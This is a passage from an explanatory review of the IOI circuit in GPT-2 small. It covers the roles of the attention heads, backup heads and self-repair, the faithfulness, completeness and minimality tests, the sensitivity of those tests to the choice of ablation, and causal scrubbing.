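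*MIB* repeated the experiment on its own dataset, without the unrelated names, and added a constant. The result was 0.048 + 2.005 S_pos + 0.768 S_tok, so position again mattered more than twice as much as token.

*MIB* also tested whether different S-Inhibition heads carry different signals. The researchers replaced the outputs of each subset of the four heads and compared the resulting logit difference with the formula's prediction for changing only one signal. Heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 together matched the position signal best, with a mean squared error of 2.45. For the token signal, the researchers chose head 8.10, with an error of 2.82, although head 7.9 had a slightly lower error of 2.80. An error of 2.82 corresponds to a typical miss of about 1.7 logits, while inverting the token signal should change the logit difference by only about 1.5. Some of the error may be ordinary variation between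 prompts, but this is weak evidence that one head carries the token signal.

### Heads that detect the repeated name

The S-Inhibition heads attend to S2, so information about S1 must reach S2 before they read from that position. Wang and colleagues patched the routes from each head at S2 to the values, keys and queries of the S-Inhibition heads. Patching the routes to the values had the largest effect, and patching the routes to the queries had no significant effect.

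Four heads act on the values. Heads 0.1 and 3.0, which Wang and colleagues called Duplicate Token Heads, attend from S2 to S1, the earlier occurrence of the same name. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from S2 to the token just after S1, as induction heads do. In the Mary and John sentence, that token is "went". An induction head would ordinarily raise the logit of "went" after the second "John". In this circuit, its output instead indicates that "John" has occurred before, and where.

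Since induction heads rely on an earlier head to record the previous token, Wang and colleagues searched for heads that affect the Induction Heads' keys at the token after S1. They found heads 2.2 and 4.11, which mainly attend to the previous token, and called them Previous Token Heads.

"Interpretability in the Wild" tests whether these heads have the same functions outside IOI prompts by running the model on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. These sequences contain no grammar or consistent use of names.

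- Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three heads that attend most from a token to its earlier copy.
- Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads.
- Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five that attend most to the token after the earlier copy, and among the 20 that contribute most to predicting the next token.

The attention patterns fit the proposed functions well, but an induction head may use more information than the standard account includes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested that account in a two-layer model without MLPs. They kept only the paths the account requires and measured how closely the model's loss on each token matched the original. A score of 0% is as inaccurate as assuming the induction heads do nothing, and 100% is a perfect match. The standard account scored 28.2%, and allowing more paths through first-layer heads raised the score to 48.6%.

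Patching the S-Inhibition heads' keys added three heads with less clear attention patterns. Head 0.10 attends from S2 to S1, but also to the tokens in between. Head 5.9 attends to the token after S1, but also to tokens before S1. Head 5.8 attends to the token after S1 more than to any other token except the start of the text, but with a weight below 0.1. Wang and colleagues called 0.10 a fuzzy Duplicate Token Head and the other two fuzzy Induction Heads, and suggested that they amplify the position signal. Head 0.10 did not stand out on the random tokens. On web text, it attends strongly to the current token, but if that token is a repeated name, it also attends to the earlier occurrence.

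### What the position signal contains

Duplicate Token Heads and Induction Heads both attend to places that depend on the position of S1, so they are a plausible source of the position signal. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing these heads' outputs with their outputs on prompts with an altered position signal. The resulting drop in logit difference was at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-Inhibition heads. Changing the names but keeping their positions produced less than 8% of that drop. The token signal therefore seems to come from somewhere else, likely the embedding of the name at S2, which the S-Inhibition heads can read directly.

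Wang and colleagues did not determine exactly what the position signal represents. They expected it to be mainly the distance between S1 and S2, because patching from prompts with a longer opening but the same distance barely changed the logit difference (3.57 instead of 3.56).

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a different answer by using a sparse autoencoder to break the output of attention layer 5 into features and removing the features one at a time. Removing three of them noticeably changed the logit difference. All three respond to a repeated token that had earlier appeared immediately before or after the word "and". This suggested that the signal is which side of "and" the repeated name was on.

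They tested the idea without the autoencoder by replacing the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at S2 with outputs from other prompts. These prompts had different names and extra text at the start and between S1 and S2, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". This preserved 93% of the logit difference, on a scale where zeroing the same outputs gives 0%. When the prompts differed only in having "alongside" instead of "and", 43% remained.

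The extra text changes the distance between S1 and S2, so the 93% result counts against the distance explanation. The 43% result counts against the idea that the heads only track whether a name came first or second. Wang and colleagues could not have distinguished these possibilities with their own templates, because all 15 join the two names with "and".

### Heads that take over after a knockout

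Most classes contain several heads with similar functions, so Wang and colleagues knocked out all three known Name Movers at once to check whether they had missed any. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

They then repeated the path patching on the damaged model and found that some heads that had made small positive contributions now supplied most of the answer. The Negative Name Movers reduced the model's preference for the right name less than before, and head 10.7 began to increase it. Wang and colleagues selected eight heads that did not belong to another class and had an effect above 2%, a cutoff they describe as arbitrary, and named them Backup Name Mover Heads.

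The eight heads behave differently from one another before the knockout. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 act much like Name Movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to IO and S1 and copy both. Head 11.2 attends more to S1 and favors the subject, while 9.7 attends to S2 and lowers the logit of the name there.

The 5% figure measures the damage left after other heads compensate for the loss of the Name Movers, an example of self-repair. It therefore understates how much the Name Movers contribute in a normal run. Because of self-repair, a knockout can make an important component look dispensable. Path patching on the intact model can instead miss components that become important only after damage.

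Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout might cause this backup behavior, since it trains a model to work when parts of it fail, but they did not establish why or how the behavior arises. It also affects what their circuit represents, because eight of the 26 heads are included mainly for what they do when other heads are missing.

### One sentence through the circuit

Consider "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" once more, this time from beginning to end.

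At "went", heads 2.2 and 4.11 attend to the first "John" and write to the residual stream that it was the previous token. At the second "John", heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend to the first "John", while heads 5.5 and 6.9 use the information stored at "went" to attend to "went". These four heads add the information that the name has occurred before and that its first occurrence came after "and".

At "to", the S-Inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and copy information about it, including the name itself, into the residual stream. The Name Movers compute their queries from that stream, so they attend less to "John" and more to "Mary". They copy "Mary" to the output, which raises its logit. The Negative Name Movers lower that logit, but not by enough to change the answer.

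If the sentence begins "When John and Mary went", the token after S1 is "and" instead of "went". The Induction Heads then attend to "and", which may partly explain why that word matters so much to the position signal.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Token after S1 | S1 |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 (fuzzy) | S2 | S1 |
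| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8 and 5.9 (fuzzy) | S2 | Token after S1 |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | Varies |

Wang and colleagues sorted the heads into these classes by judgment, mainly from attention patterns and patching results. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, checked the grouping without relying on anyone's description of the heads. If two heads have the same function, swapping their weights should make little difference to the model's predictions. For each pair, they swapped the query and key weights and, separately, the value and output weights, then measured how much the predictions changed over 40 prompts.

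The test covered 18 heads in six classes, which is the size of the circuit without its backup heads. It used a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when heads resemble their own class more than other classes. The published classes scored 0.21, and random groups scored −0.28. The other Name Movers were also closer to head 10.0 than heads from other classes were. So the classes reflect real similarities, but a score of 0.21 means they still overlap a lot.

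### What the search left out

Wang and colleagues searched only for attention heads, but the heads cannot complete the task without the MLPs. Knocking out the first MLP, MLP0, makes the wrong name more likely than the right one. Knocking out any one of the other 11 has little effect, but knocking out all 11 together lowers the logit difference to −1.1, or odds of about three to one in favor of the wrong name.

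*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) describes MLP0 as an extended embedding, meaning it helps turn each token into the form that later layers use. This would explain why removing it is so damaging, and it fits the copy-score test, which starts from the stream just after MLP0. The paper also found that the other MLPs still didn't contribute significantly individually after further training on the IOI task.

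The combined effect of the later MLPs is harder to explain, and the knockout result is compatible with two possibilities. The MLPs may share some calculation that the task needs, with enough overlap that the model can do without any one of them. Or replacing 11 MLPs at once may disturb the residual stream so much that the heads stop working properly. Wang and colleagues left a closer study of the MLPs to later work. They also list the layer norms and the attention patterns of the S-Inhibition heads as things they do not understand.

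"Interpretability in the Wild" provides less evidence for the early heads than for the Name Movers, whose copying it tests on the weights. It reports that the equivalent checks for the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads were omitted for lack of time. For the Duplicate Token Heads, these checks would have examined whether the query and key weights respond to matching tokens, and whether the value and output weights copy information about position. For the Induction Heads, the paper omits the weight analysis that Elhage and colleagues used to confirm copying and the link to previous-token heads. It also does not investigate how an Induction Head's output comes to act as a position signal, a use that the original description of these heads does not include.

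## Testing the whole circuit: faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues found their 26 heads by tracing one set of connections at a time, so the search did not show whether the heads can do the task together. They also had reason to doubt that they had found everything, because the Backup Name Movers only became important after a knockout. They therefore proposed three tests of the whole circuit. A circuit is faithful if it performs as well as the full model, complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task, and minimal if it includes nothing unnecessary.

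All three tests use the same measure of performance, the average logit difference when the circuit runs alone:

F(C) = E[ logit of IO − logit of S, computed by C(x) ]

E is the average over IOI prompts x, and C(x) is the model's output when every head outside C is set to its average value on ABC prompts. For the full model M, F(M) = 3.56. The tests also apply F to C \ K, the circuit without the heads in a set K, and to M \ K, the full model with only the heads in K knocked out.

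### Faithfulness

The first test measures the distance between the circuit and the full model:

faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

Wang and colleagues measured a logit difference of 3.56 for the full model and 3.10 for the circuit. The gap is 0.46, so the circuit recovers 87% of the full model's performance. The circuit favors the right name by about 22 to 1, compared with 35 to 1 for the full model.

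When Wang and colleagues removed the four S-Inhibition Heads from the circuit, F fell to 0.24, even though the MLPs were still running. Keeping the MLPs therefore does not guarantee a high score, and the test can reject a circuit that lacks an essential step.

An appendix table in the same paper compares the circuit's score before and after removing head 9.9. It lists the whole circuit's score as 2.62, which would be 74% of F(M). The paper does not explain why this is lower than 3.10.

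A percentage like 87% also assumes that a logit difference of zero means total failure. Many later papers instead measure performance relative to an empty circuit, in which everything is knocked out. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a version equivalent to

faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

where ∅ is the empty circuit and a perfect circuit scores 1. The correction is probably small for IOI. If the empty circuit scored 0.24, like the circuit without its S-Inhibition Heads, the result would be 86%.

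The correction can matter much more elsewhere, as in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026), which studied how a model with four billion parameters learns from examples in its prompt to label sentences with arbitrary words. For one type of label, the intact model's log-probability for the right label was 1.13 higher than for the wrong one. When Gao and Gao kept 67 heads at the last position and replaced the rest with averages over ordinary text, this difference fell to −0.79. But it was −0.83 with a random set of 67 heads and −0.82 with no heads kept, so the test gave no information about which heads mattered.

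The test became informative when the replacement values came from closely matched prompts. With these values, an enlarged circuit of 79 heads kept about 0.67 out of 1.14, while a random set of similar size kept about 0.16. Wang and colleagues also used matched prompts, which is one reason to take their score seriously. However, the IOI circuit's score changes with other kinds of knockout.

Another weakness is that F averages over prompts before the test compares the circuit with the model, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. If the full model scored 3 on one prompt and 4 on another, a circuit that scored 4 on the first and 3 on the second would have a gap of zero. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, a critique of these three tests, argues more generally that their exact formulas can give counterintuitive results, even though the tests sound reasonable when described in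 words.

### How a faithful circuit can omit half the mechanism

Wang and colleagues use an example to show why faithfulness is not enough. Suppose a model contains two separate sub-circuits, C₁ and C₂, each of which solves the task, and combines their results with an OR operation. For illustration, let the logit difference be 4 if at least one sub-circuit works and 0 if neither does. The table compares a proposed circuit containing only C₁ with one containing both.

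| Parts removed (K) | Circuit with only C₁ | Circuit with C₁ and C₂ | Full model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C₁ | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| C₂ | Not applicable | 4 | 4 |
| Both | Not applicable | 0 | 0 |

Both proposed circuits match the full model when nothing is removed, so both are perfectly faithful. If we remove C₁, the first circuit has nothing left and scores 0, but the full model still has C₂ and scores 4.

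Noising one component at a time misses this kind of structure, as with the OR gate described earlier. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain that a search that removes unimportant connections one by one will delete the first branch it tests, which makes the second branch essential. Which branch ends up in the circuit therefore depends on the order of the search.

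Chen and colleagues also looked for OR structures in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They ran an automated search once by noising and once by denoising, and classed a connection as part of an OR if only the denoising search found it. Where several such connections led into the same component, they almost always came from heads that Wang and colleagues had assigned the same function. This fits the finding that most classes contain several similar heads. It also suggests that the original search may have missed some of these connections, since path patching from ABC prompts is a form of noising.

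### Completeness

To detect missing parts, Wang and colleagues require the circuit and the full model to stay similar when the same heads are removed from both. For a set K of heads in the circuit,

incompleteness score = |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

A complete circuit has a small score for every K. If K is empty, the score is the faithfulness gap, so a complete circuit must also be faithful. In the OR example, the circuit with only C₁ is incomplete because its score is 4 when K = C₁.

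The 26 heads form 2²⁶ possible sets, about 67 million, which is too many to test. Wang and colleagues first tried ten random sets, then the classes of heads, such as all the S-Inhibition Heads. They describe all the scores as small.

The published figures for the Name Movers are hard to reconcile with that description. When Wang and colleagues knocked these three heads out of the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, to about 3.4. But the circuit without them scores 2.11 in the appendix table. The gap of about 1.3 is more than a third of F(M). The table's figures may come from a different run, since they also include the lower score for the whole circuit, but that discrepancy is only about 0.5.

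The third method was a greedy search for sets that make the circuit and the model diverge:

1. Start with K empty.
2. Choose ten heads at random from those still in the circuit.
3. Test each of the ten and add the one with the highest score to K.
4. Repeat from step 2.

The method is called greedy because it takes the best immediate option at each step. Wang and colleagues ran it ten times and kept the sets with the highest incompleteness scores, including sets from partway through a run. According to the main text, step 3 maximizes the incompleteness score. In the appendix's pseudocode, it instead selects the head whose removal changes the circuit's performance the most, without checking the full model. Either way, the search covers few of the possible sets, so larger gaps may exist.

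It found scores as high as 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference and nearly seven times the faithfulness gap. A score of 3.09 could mean, for example, that the damaged circuit has no preference between the names while the damaged model still strongly prefers the right one. (The match with the 87% faithfulness figure is a coincidence.)

One of the sets contains two Name Movers (9.9 and 9.6), two Induction Heads (5.8 and 5.5, one of them fuzzy) and a Previous Token Head (2.2). A failure on a single class would suggest that the model has other heads with the same function, but this mixture doesn't indicate a particular missing function. Wang and colleagues left explaining these sets to future work.

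The four sets they list do have something in common, which is easier to see with the heads sorted by class:

| Set | Previous Token | Induction | Other classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 2.2 | 5.5, 5.8 | Name Movers 9.6 and 9.9 |
| Second | 4.11 | 5.8 | Name Mover 9.9, S-Inhibition Head 8.6, both Negative Name Movers |
| Third | 2.2, 4.11 | 5.5 | Negative Name Mover 10.7 |
| Fourth | 2.2 | 5.8 | Name Mover 9.9, Duplicate Token Head 3.0, Backup Name Mover 11.2, both Negative Name Movers |

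Each of the four sets contains at least one Previous Token Head (2.2 or 4.11) and at least one Induction Head (5.5 or 5.8). These heads help detect the repeated name, so the model may have other ways of detecting it that the circuit lacks. This is only a guess, because there are only four sets and some could come from the same run.

### Minimality

The full model passes the first two tests perfectly, since it is identical to itself. Wang and colleagues therefore also ask whether each head in the circuit is needed. Simply removing one head at a time would not work. In the OR example, removing a component from C₁ changes nothing while C₂ is intact, even though C₁ is a real part of the mechanism. So they first remove a set K of other heads, then measure the effect of removing head v as well:

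minimality score = |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

A head passes if some choice of K gives it a high score. In the OR example, a component of C₁ passes with K = C₂, because the logit difference falls from 4 to 0.

The table shows five of the 26 results. The percentages are relative to F(M).

| Head v | Heads already removed (K) | F before removing v | F after removing v | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
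| 0.1, Duplicate Token | 0.10, 3.0 | 1.90 | 0.60 | 37% |
| 8.10, S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 | 1.01 | 0.24 | 22% |
| 5.8, fuzzy Induction | 10.7, 11.10 | 4.07 | 3.83 | 7% |
| 9.6, Name Mover | 9.9, 10.0 | 1.91 | 2.11 | 6% |
| 11.9, Backup Name Mover | The other Name Movers, including backups, and both Negative Name Movers | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1% |

To test head 8.10, Wang and colleagues first removed the other three S-Inhibition Heads, which left a logit difference of 1.01. Removing 8.10 as well reduced it to 0.24. The score is this drop of 0.77, or 22% of F(M), so 8.10 clearly contributes when the rest of its class is removed.

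The evidence for head 11.9 is much weaker. Wang and colleagues removed the 12 other heads in the circuit that write names at the last position, which reduced the logit difference to 0.45. Also removing 11.9 reduced it to 0.41. The score of 0.04 is 1.1% of F(M), and they considered an effect of at least 1% nontrivial. Because the table rounds to two decimals, the true score could be between about 0.8% and 1.4% of F(M). Head 9.0 has the same figures.

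Head 9.6, one of the three main Name Movers, passes the minimality test even though removing it after the other two raises the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. The formula takes the absolute value of the change, so a head can pass whether removing it improves or worsens performance. The backup heads may overcompensate for losing the last Name Mover, though Wang and colleagues don't discuss this result.

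*Interpretability in the Wild* chose K, the set of other heads to remove, separately for each head so that the head's effect would be visible. For most heads, K consisted of heads from the same class, but some needed "a more careful choice". For example, the fuzzy Induction Heads 5.8 and 5.9 were tested after removing the two Negative Name Movers instead of other Induction Heads. Each head has about 34 million possible sets K, and the minimality test requires only one that makes the head's effect visible.

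This makes minimality much easier to pass than completeness, where a single bad set is enough to fail. The scores also cover only heads already in the circuit. Adding some of the other 118 heads and checking how often they pass with a well-chosen K would help show how much an effect of 1% means.

Gao and Gao point out that Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion is weaker than requiring each head to matter in the intact network. None of the heads in Gao and Gao's circuit would do well on that stricter test. In the four-billion-parameter model, the largest effect of removing a single head from the circuit was 0.14, although removing 20 similar heads together lowered their measure by 0.74. They therefore describe large groups of heads and do not claim to have a minimal set. They did not run Wang and colleagues' test.

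### A simpler circuit for comparison

A circuit's score is easier to judge when compared with that of a worse circuit. Wang and colleagues built a "naive" circuit with 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit. It consists of the three Name Movers, the four S-Inhibition Heads, two Induction Heads, two Duplicate Token Heads and the two Previous Token Heads. It leaves out all the backup heads, both Negative Name Movers and three of the heads that help detect the repeated name.

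The naive circuit has a faithfulness gap of 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. Wang and colleagues call the two comparable, but by this measure the naive circuit is more faithful.

The minimality results suggest that the naive circuit's gap is smaller because the effects of two omissions nearly cancel. The naive circuit lacks the two Negative Name Movers, and removing just these heads from the full circuit raises its logit difference to 4.07, well above the model's 3.56. The naive circuit also lacks 11 heads whose removal lowers the logit difference in the minimality tests. So the smaller gap does not mean that the naive circuit is closer to how the model works.

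Gao and Gao ran into a similar problem. Their models also contain heads that work against the right answer, and the final version of their circuit for the four-billion-parameter model, with 189 heads, performed better than the intact model. A score above 100% means that the circuit has left out something that affects the model's output.

The completeness test distinguishes the full IOI circuit from the naive one. When Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the model and the naive circuit, the model kept much more of its performance, whether they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. These easier tests therefore revealed that the naive circuit is incomplete, which makes the full circuit's results on them more meaningful. Ten random sets out of 67 million would otherwise be weak evidence, but the naive circuit's failure shows that such sets can expose missing heads.

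The completeness test works here partly because the backup heads change their behavior when the Name Movers are knocked out, but it would not detect every omission. Suppose a model adds three independent contributions of 3, 2 and −2, and the proposed circuit contains only the first. The circuit and the model both score 3, or 0 if the first contribution is removed from both. The circuit therefore passes for every K, even though it omits two active parts of the model. K can only include parts of the circuit, so the two omitted parts always stay in the model and cancel out.

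The full circuit loses its advantage on the greedy sets, where both circuits have similarly large scores. Both may lack something important, or the search may find combinations of knockouts that push the network into such an unusual state that no small circuit would follow the full model. Wang and colleagues' results do not distinguish between these explanations, but they do show that adding 13 heads to the naive circuit did not fix its worst failures.

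### From performance to explanation

Wang and colleagues concluded that the three criteria support their explanation but also reveal gaps in it, since the circuit "fails to pass the most challenging tests". The faithfulness result is good evidence that the 26 heads, together with the MLPs, can produce most of the average logit difference on these templates, but the completeness results give reason to doubt that the circuit is the whole mechanism.

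A circuit may be able to produce a behavior without being needed for it, because other components may compensate when the circuit is removed. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) therefore supplements faithfulness with a measure called "kill", the effect of knocking out the circuit while the rest of the model keeps running.

Other researchers now use this kind of removal as their definition of completeness. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the formula is equivalent to

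completeness = (F(M \ C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

and a perfect circuit scores 0, because nothing outside it can do the task. Apart from the scaling, this is the original incompleteness score with K equal to the whole circuit. Chen and colleagues also measure completeness by removing the circuit, citing the concern that testing too few sets K makes the original version unreliable.

The newer definition takes much less computation to test, since it needs only one set, and it detects the missing branch in the OR example. But it can miss failures that a search over many sets might reveal. It also gives a good score to any circuit that contains one indispensable part. If a task needs both A and B, removing A alone is enough to break it, so a circuit consisting only of A counts as complete. The faithfulness test is needed to detect that B is missing. A circuit described as "complete" in a recent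 paper may therefore have passed a very different test from the one the IOI circuit failed.

These scores do not measure whether the connections that Wang and colleagues drew between the 26 heads are correct. The tests knock out whole heads, so the remaining heads can still influence each other through any route in the model, including routes missing from the diagram. The scores also do not depend on the functions proposed for the heads. If Wang and colleagues had mistaken the S-Inhibition Heads for Name Movers, the same 26 heads would still have recovered 87% of the logit difference. Evidence for what each head does has to come from experiments on the heads themselves.

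## Repeating the tests with other knockouts

Wang and colleagues got their score of 87% by knocking out whole heads, replacing their outputs with averages over a few ABC prompts. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in other ways to see how much the score depends on these details. Some versions of the test gave scores far above 100%.

### Six choices in one experiment

Miller and colleagues describe a knockout experiment by six choices. The table lists them, with the options Wang and colleagues used to test faithfulness.

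| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Granularity | Heads and MLPs, separate query, key and value inputs, single neurons, or sparse features | Heads |
| Component type | Nodes, edges, or branches (complete paths from input to output) | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, mean, or resample | Mean |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those the circuit specifies | Specified positions |
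| Direction | Damage a clean run, or restore a corrupted one | Damage a clean run |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside |

The last two choices determine what counts as success. If a circuit is good, damaging everything outside it should leave the behavior intact, while damaging the circuit should break the behavior. In a corrupted run, restoring the circuit should bring the behavior back, and restoring everything else should not.

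Miller and colleagues compared seven studies published between 2020 and 2023, and no two made all six choices the same way. The closest pairs differ in only one. For example, an automated search method and a study of how GPT-2 small compares years used the same settings, except that the search method replaced edges and the study replaced whole paths. How much these differences matter depends on how much the choices affect the scores.

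### How the IOI score moves

Wang and colleagues' node test leaves the 26 heads connected in ways that their diagram doesn't show. For instance, the Name Movers can read the Induction Heads' output at S2 directly, although the diagram includes only a route through the S-Inhibition Heads. An edge test blocks these extra connections.

Miller and colleagues found that a stricter test, mean ablation of edges at the specified token positions, raised the score substantially, to a median well over 100%. They call this result concerning because they consider this version of the test the closest match to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis. The edge test may cut connections that the Negative Name Movers need, but Miller and colleagues do not establish the cause.

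Other changes also moved the score:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
| --- | --- |
| Edges instead of nodes | Much higher |
| Resampling instead of means | Lower, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes |
| All token positions treated alike | Lower |
| BABA prompts instead of ABBA prompts | Higher |
| More ABC prompts in each average | Higher |

The effects of resampling and of the number of ABC prompts are probably related. Averaging over a single ABC prompt is the same as resampling, and it carries that prompt's names into the run. With more prompts, each name contributes less to the average, so the replacement is less likely to push the model toward a wrong answer. Averaging over more prompts would therefore have given Wang and colleagues a higher score.

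*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* found a similar gap when it measured the circuit's performance relative to an empty circuit. The circuit scored 0.956 under mean ablation, 0.906 under optimal ablation and 0.644 under resampling.

Resampling had a stronger effect in a larger language model, Pythia 2.8B, on a circuit that helps recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When Miller and colleagues replaced all the model's activations with averages, accuracy was about 33%, as expected from guessing among three sports. When they resampled instead, accuracy was 0%, both for the fully ablated model and for the circuit. The replacement values always came from an athlete in a different sport, so they supplied a specific wrong answer. This result does not refute the claim made by the researchers who found the circuit, because they were trying to locate where the model recalls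 the fact, not to isolate everything it needs.

But resampling does not always give the lower score. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) inserted activations from corrupted prompts to evaluate circuits that complete Python documentation. Under mean ablation, a circuit in Gemma-3-1B and one in Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. A researcher therefore cannot correct for the choice of knockout by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

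### Average scores and single prompts

Even with the knockout fixed, there are two ways to calculate the percentage. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then divided the circuit's average by the model's. Miller and colleagues also calculated a percentage for each prompt and averaged those. Two invented prompts show how the results can differ:

| | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Percentage recovered |
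| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt 1 | 1 | 2 | 200% |
| Prompt 2 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 140% |

Dividing the averages gives 3/3, or 100%, while averaging the two percentages gives 140%. If mᵢ is the model's logit difference on prompt i and pᵢ is the fraction the circuit recovers, then

percentage of averages = 100 × Σ mᵢpᵢ / Σ mᵢ

average of percentages = 100 × (1/n) Σ pᵢ

where n is the number of prompts. The former gives more weight to prompts on which the model strongly prefers the right name, and the latter weights all prompts equally. On the IOI prompts, the average of percentages was substantially higher. It follows from the formulas that the circuit tends to recover a larger percentage on prompts where the model's own preference is weak.

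The average of percentages is not necessarily better, because a single prompt can dominate it. If the model's logit difference on a prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the circuit recovers 10,000%. Miller and colleagues found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The percentage of averages is more stable, but it doesn't show how much the circuit's performance varies.

Even without the outliers, the variation is large, with the middle half of the prompts spanning up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. They argue that a good circuit should also have low variance, since otherwise researchers may have selected components whose errors cancel out. They recommend reporting worst-case performance alongside the average.

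### A model whose algorithm is known

Nobody knows the correct circuit in GPT-2 small independently of these tests. Miller and colleagues therefore also studied models made with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One of them, X-Proportion, appeared in the earlier discussion of knockouts. It calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". Given "y, x, z, x, w", it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5.

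X-Proportion has two layers with one attention head each, but the program uses only the first MLP and the second head. The connection from the input to the second head supplies only position information, so the circuit needs that connection under zero ablation but not under resampling.

This ambiguity had already affected an earlier study, which tested three automated circuit-search algorithms on X-Proportion and a second Tracr model that reverses a sequence. The study counted a connection as correct if the model needed it under zero ablation, but the algorithms used resampling or an approximation of it. None of them fully recovered the supposedly correct circuits. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuits as the connections needed under resampling, and adapted two of the algorithms to evaluate edges instead of nodes. All three algorithms then recovered the circuits perfectly.

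### How far the ablation defines the task

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts does not by itself determine the best circuit, because "the ablation partly determines the task." This is clearly right for X-Proportion, where resampling supplies the position information, so the circuit doesn't have to find it. Asking for "the" circuit therefore leaves open whether the circuit must find the position itself.

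The choice of knockout also seems to matter in trained models. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) compared circuits found with mean and zero ablation for operations such as swapping and reversing. The circuits were similar in size but often had different components. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) extended the comparison to seven choices made when searching for an IOI circuit.

The claim fits the IOI scores less well. Miller and colleagues tested the IOI circuit only with means and resampled values, both taken from ABC prompts. Both methods therefore test only the choice of name, yet their scores differ. The effect of misleading names explains this better. The full model never has to resist false information on a normal prompt, which is a reason not to count doing so as an extra task that resampling adds.

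Changing from nodes to edges tests a more specific claim about how the heads are connected, but it does not redefine the task either. The two ways of averaging summarize the same outputs differently. So an ambiguous task explains only some of the sensitivity that Miller and colleagues found. The rest comes from side effects of the replacement values, from testing different claims, and from the choice of statistic.

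If the task is ambiguous, researchers can resolve the ambiguity by stating which information the circuit is given without computing it. Stating the method does not remove a knockout's side effects, so a good circuit should perform well under several reasonable replacements. The IOI circuit does this only in part. It recovers much of the average logit difference with both mean and resampled activations, but the 87% figure depends on the knockout as well as the circuit.

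### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a stricter test that can cover both the connections in a circuit and the function of each part. The researcher first states a hypothesis about what each component computes. The algorithm then makes every replacement that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true.

Suppose a model takes three numbers, and a researcher claims that component A checks only whether the first number is greater than 3. On the input (5, 6, 7), A should then give an equivalent output if it receives (8, 0, 4) instead, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. A component that supposedly does nothing useful can take its output from any input. For a whole network, the procedure is:

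1. Choose a reference input and start from the model's output.
2. For each component that the hypothesis includes, randomly choose another input that agrees with the reference on the property the component is said to compute.
3. Work out the component's output for that new input, applying the same rule to the components that feed into it.
4. Wherever the hypothesis treats an input to a component as irrelevant, insert its activation from a random example.
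5. Repeat for many reference inputs and compare the average performance with the normal model's.

Because each step triggers further replacements, a single run can combine activations from many inputs. Redwood tested an account of how a small transformer checks whether parentheses are balanced, using up to 51 inputs in a single run. The full account recovered 72% of the model's performance, while less detailed versions recovered 84% and 88%. A simple account of induction heads recovered 35%, which rose to 86% after the researchers allowed information through more routes.

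Variengien, who co-wrote the IOI study, later applied causal scrubbing to the IOI circuit in two experiments. In both, the routes in the hypothesis received the original prompt, and all other routes received prompts from the same template with random names. This tests the connections in the diagram but not the function assigned to each head. Testing the functions would also require swapping activations between prompts that a head is supposed to treat alike.

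One experiment allowed information to pass through any MLP along the circuit's routes, in keeping with the original study's decision not to analyze MLPs. The average logit difference was 1.85, or 50% of the normal value. The other experiment allowed only direct interactions between heads inside the circuit, but placed fewer restrictions on how information from the input first reached them. The average there was 0.83, or 22% of the normal value.

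The results varied greatly between samples. In the 50% experiment, the standard deviation was 2.13, larger than the average. If the results roughly followed a normal distribution, the scrubbed model would score the wrong name higher about 19% of the time. With 100 samples, though, the standard error of the average is about 0.21, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the 50% and 100% experiments.

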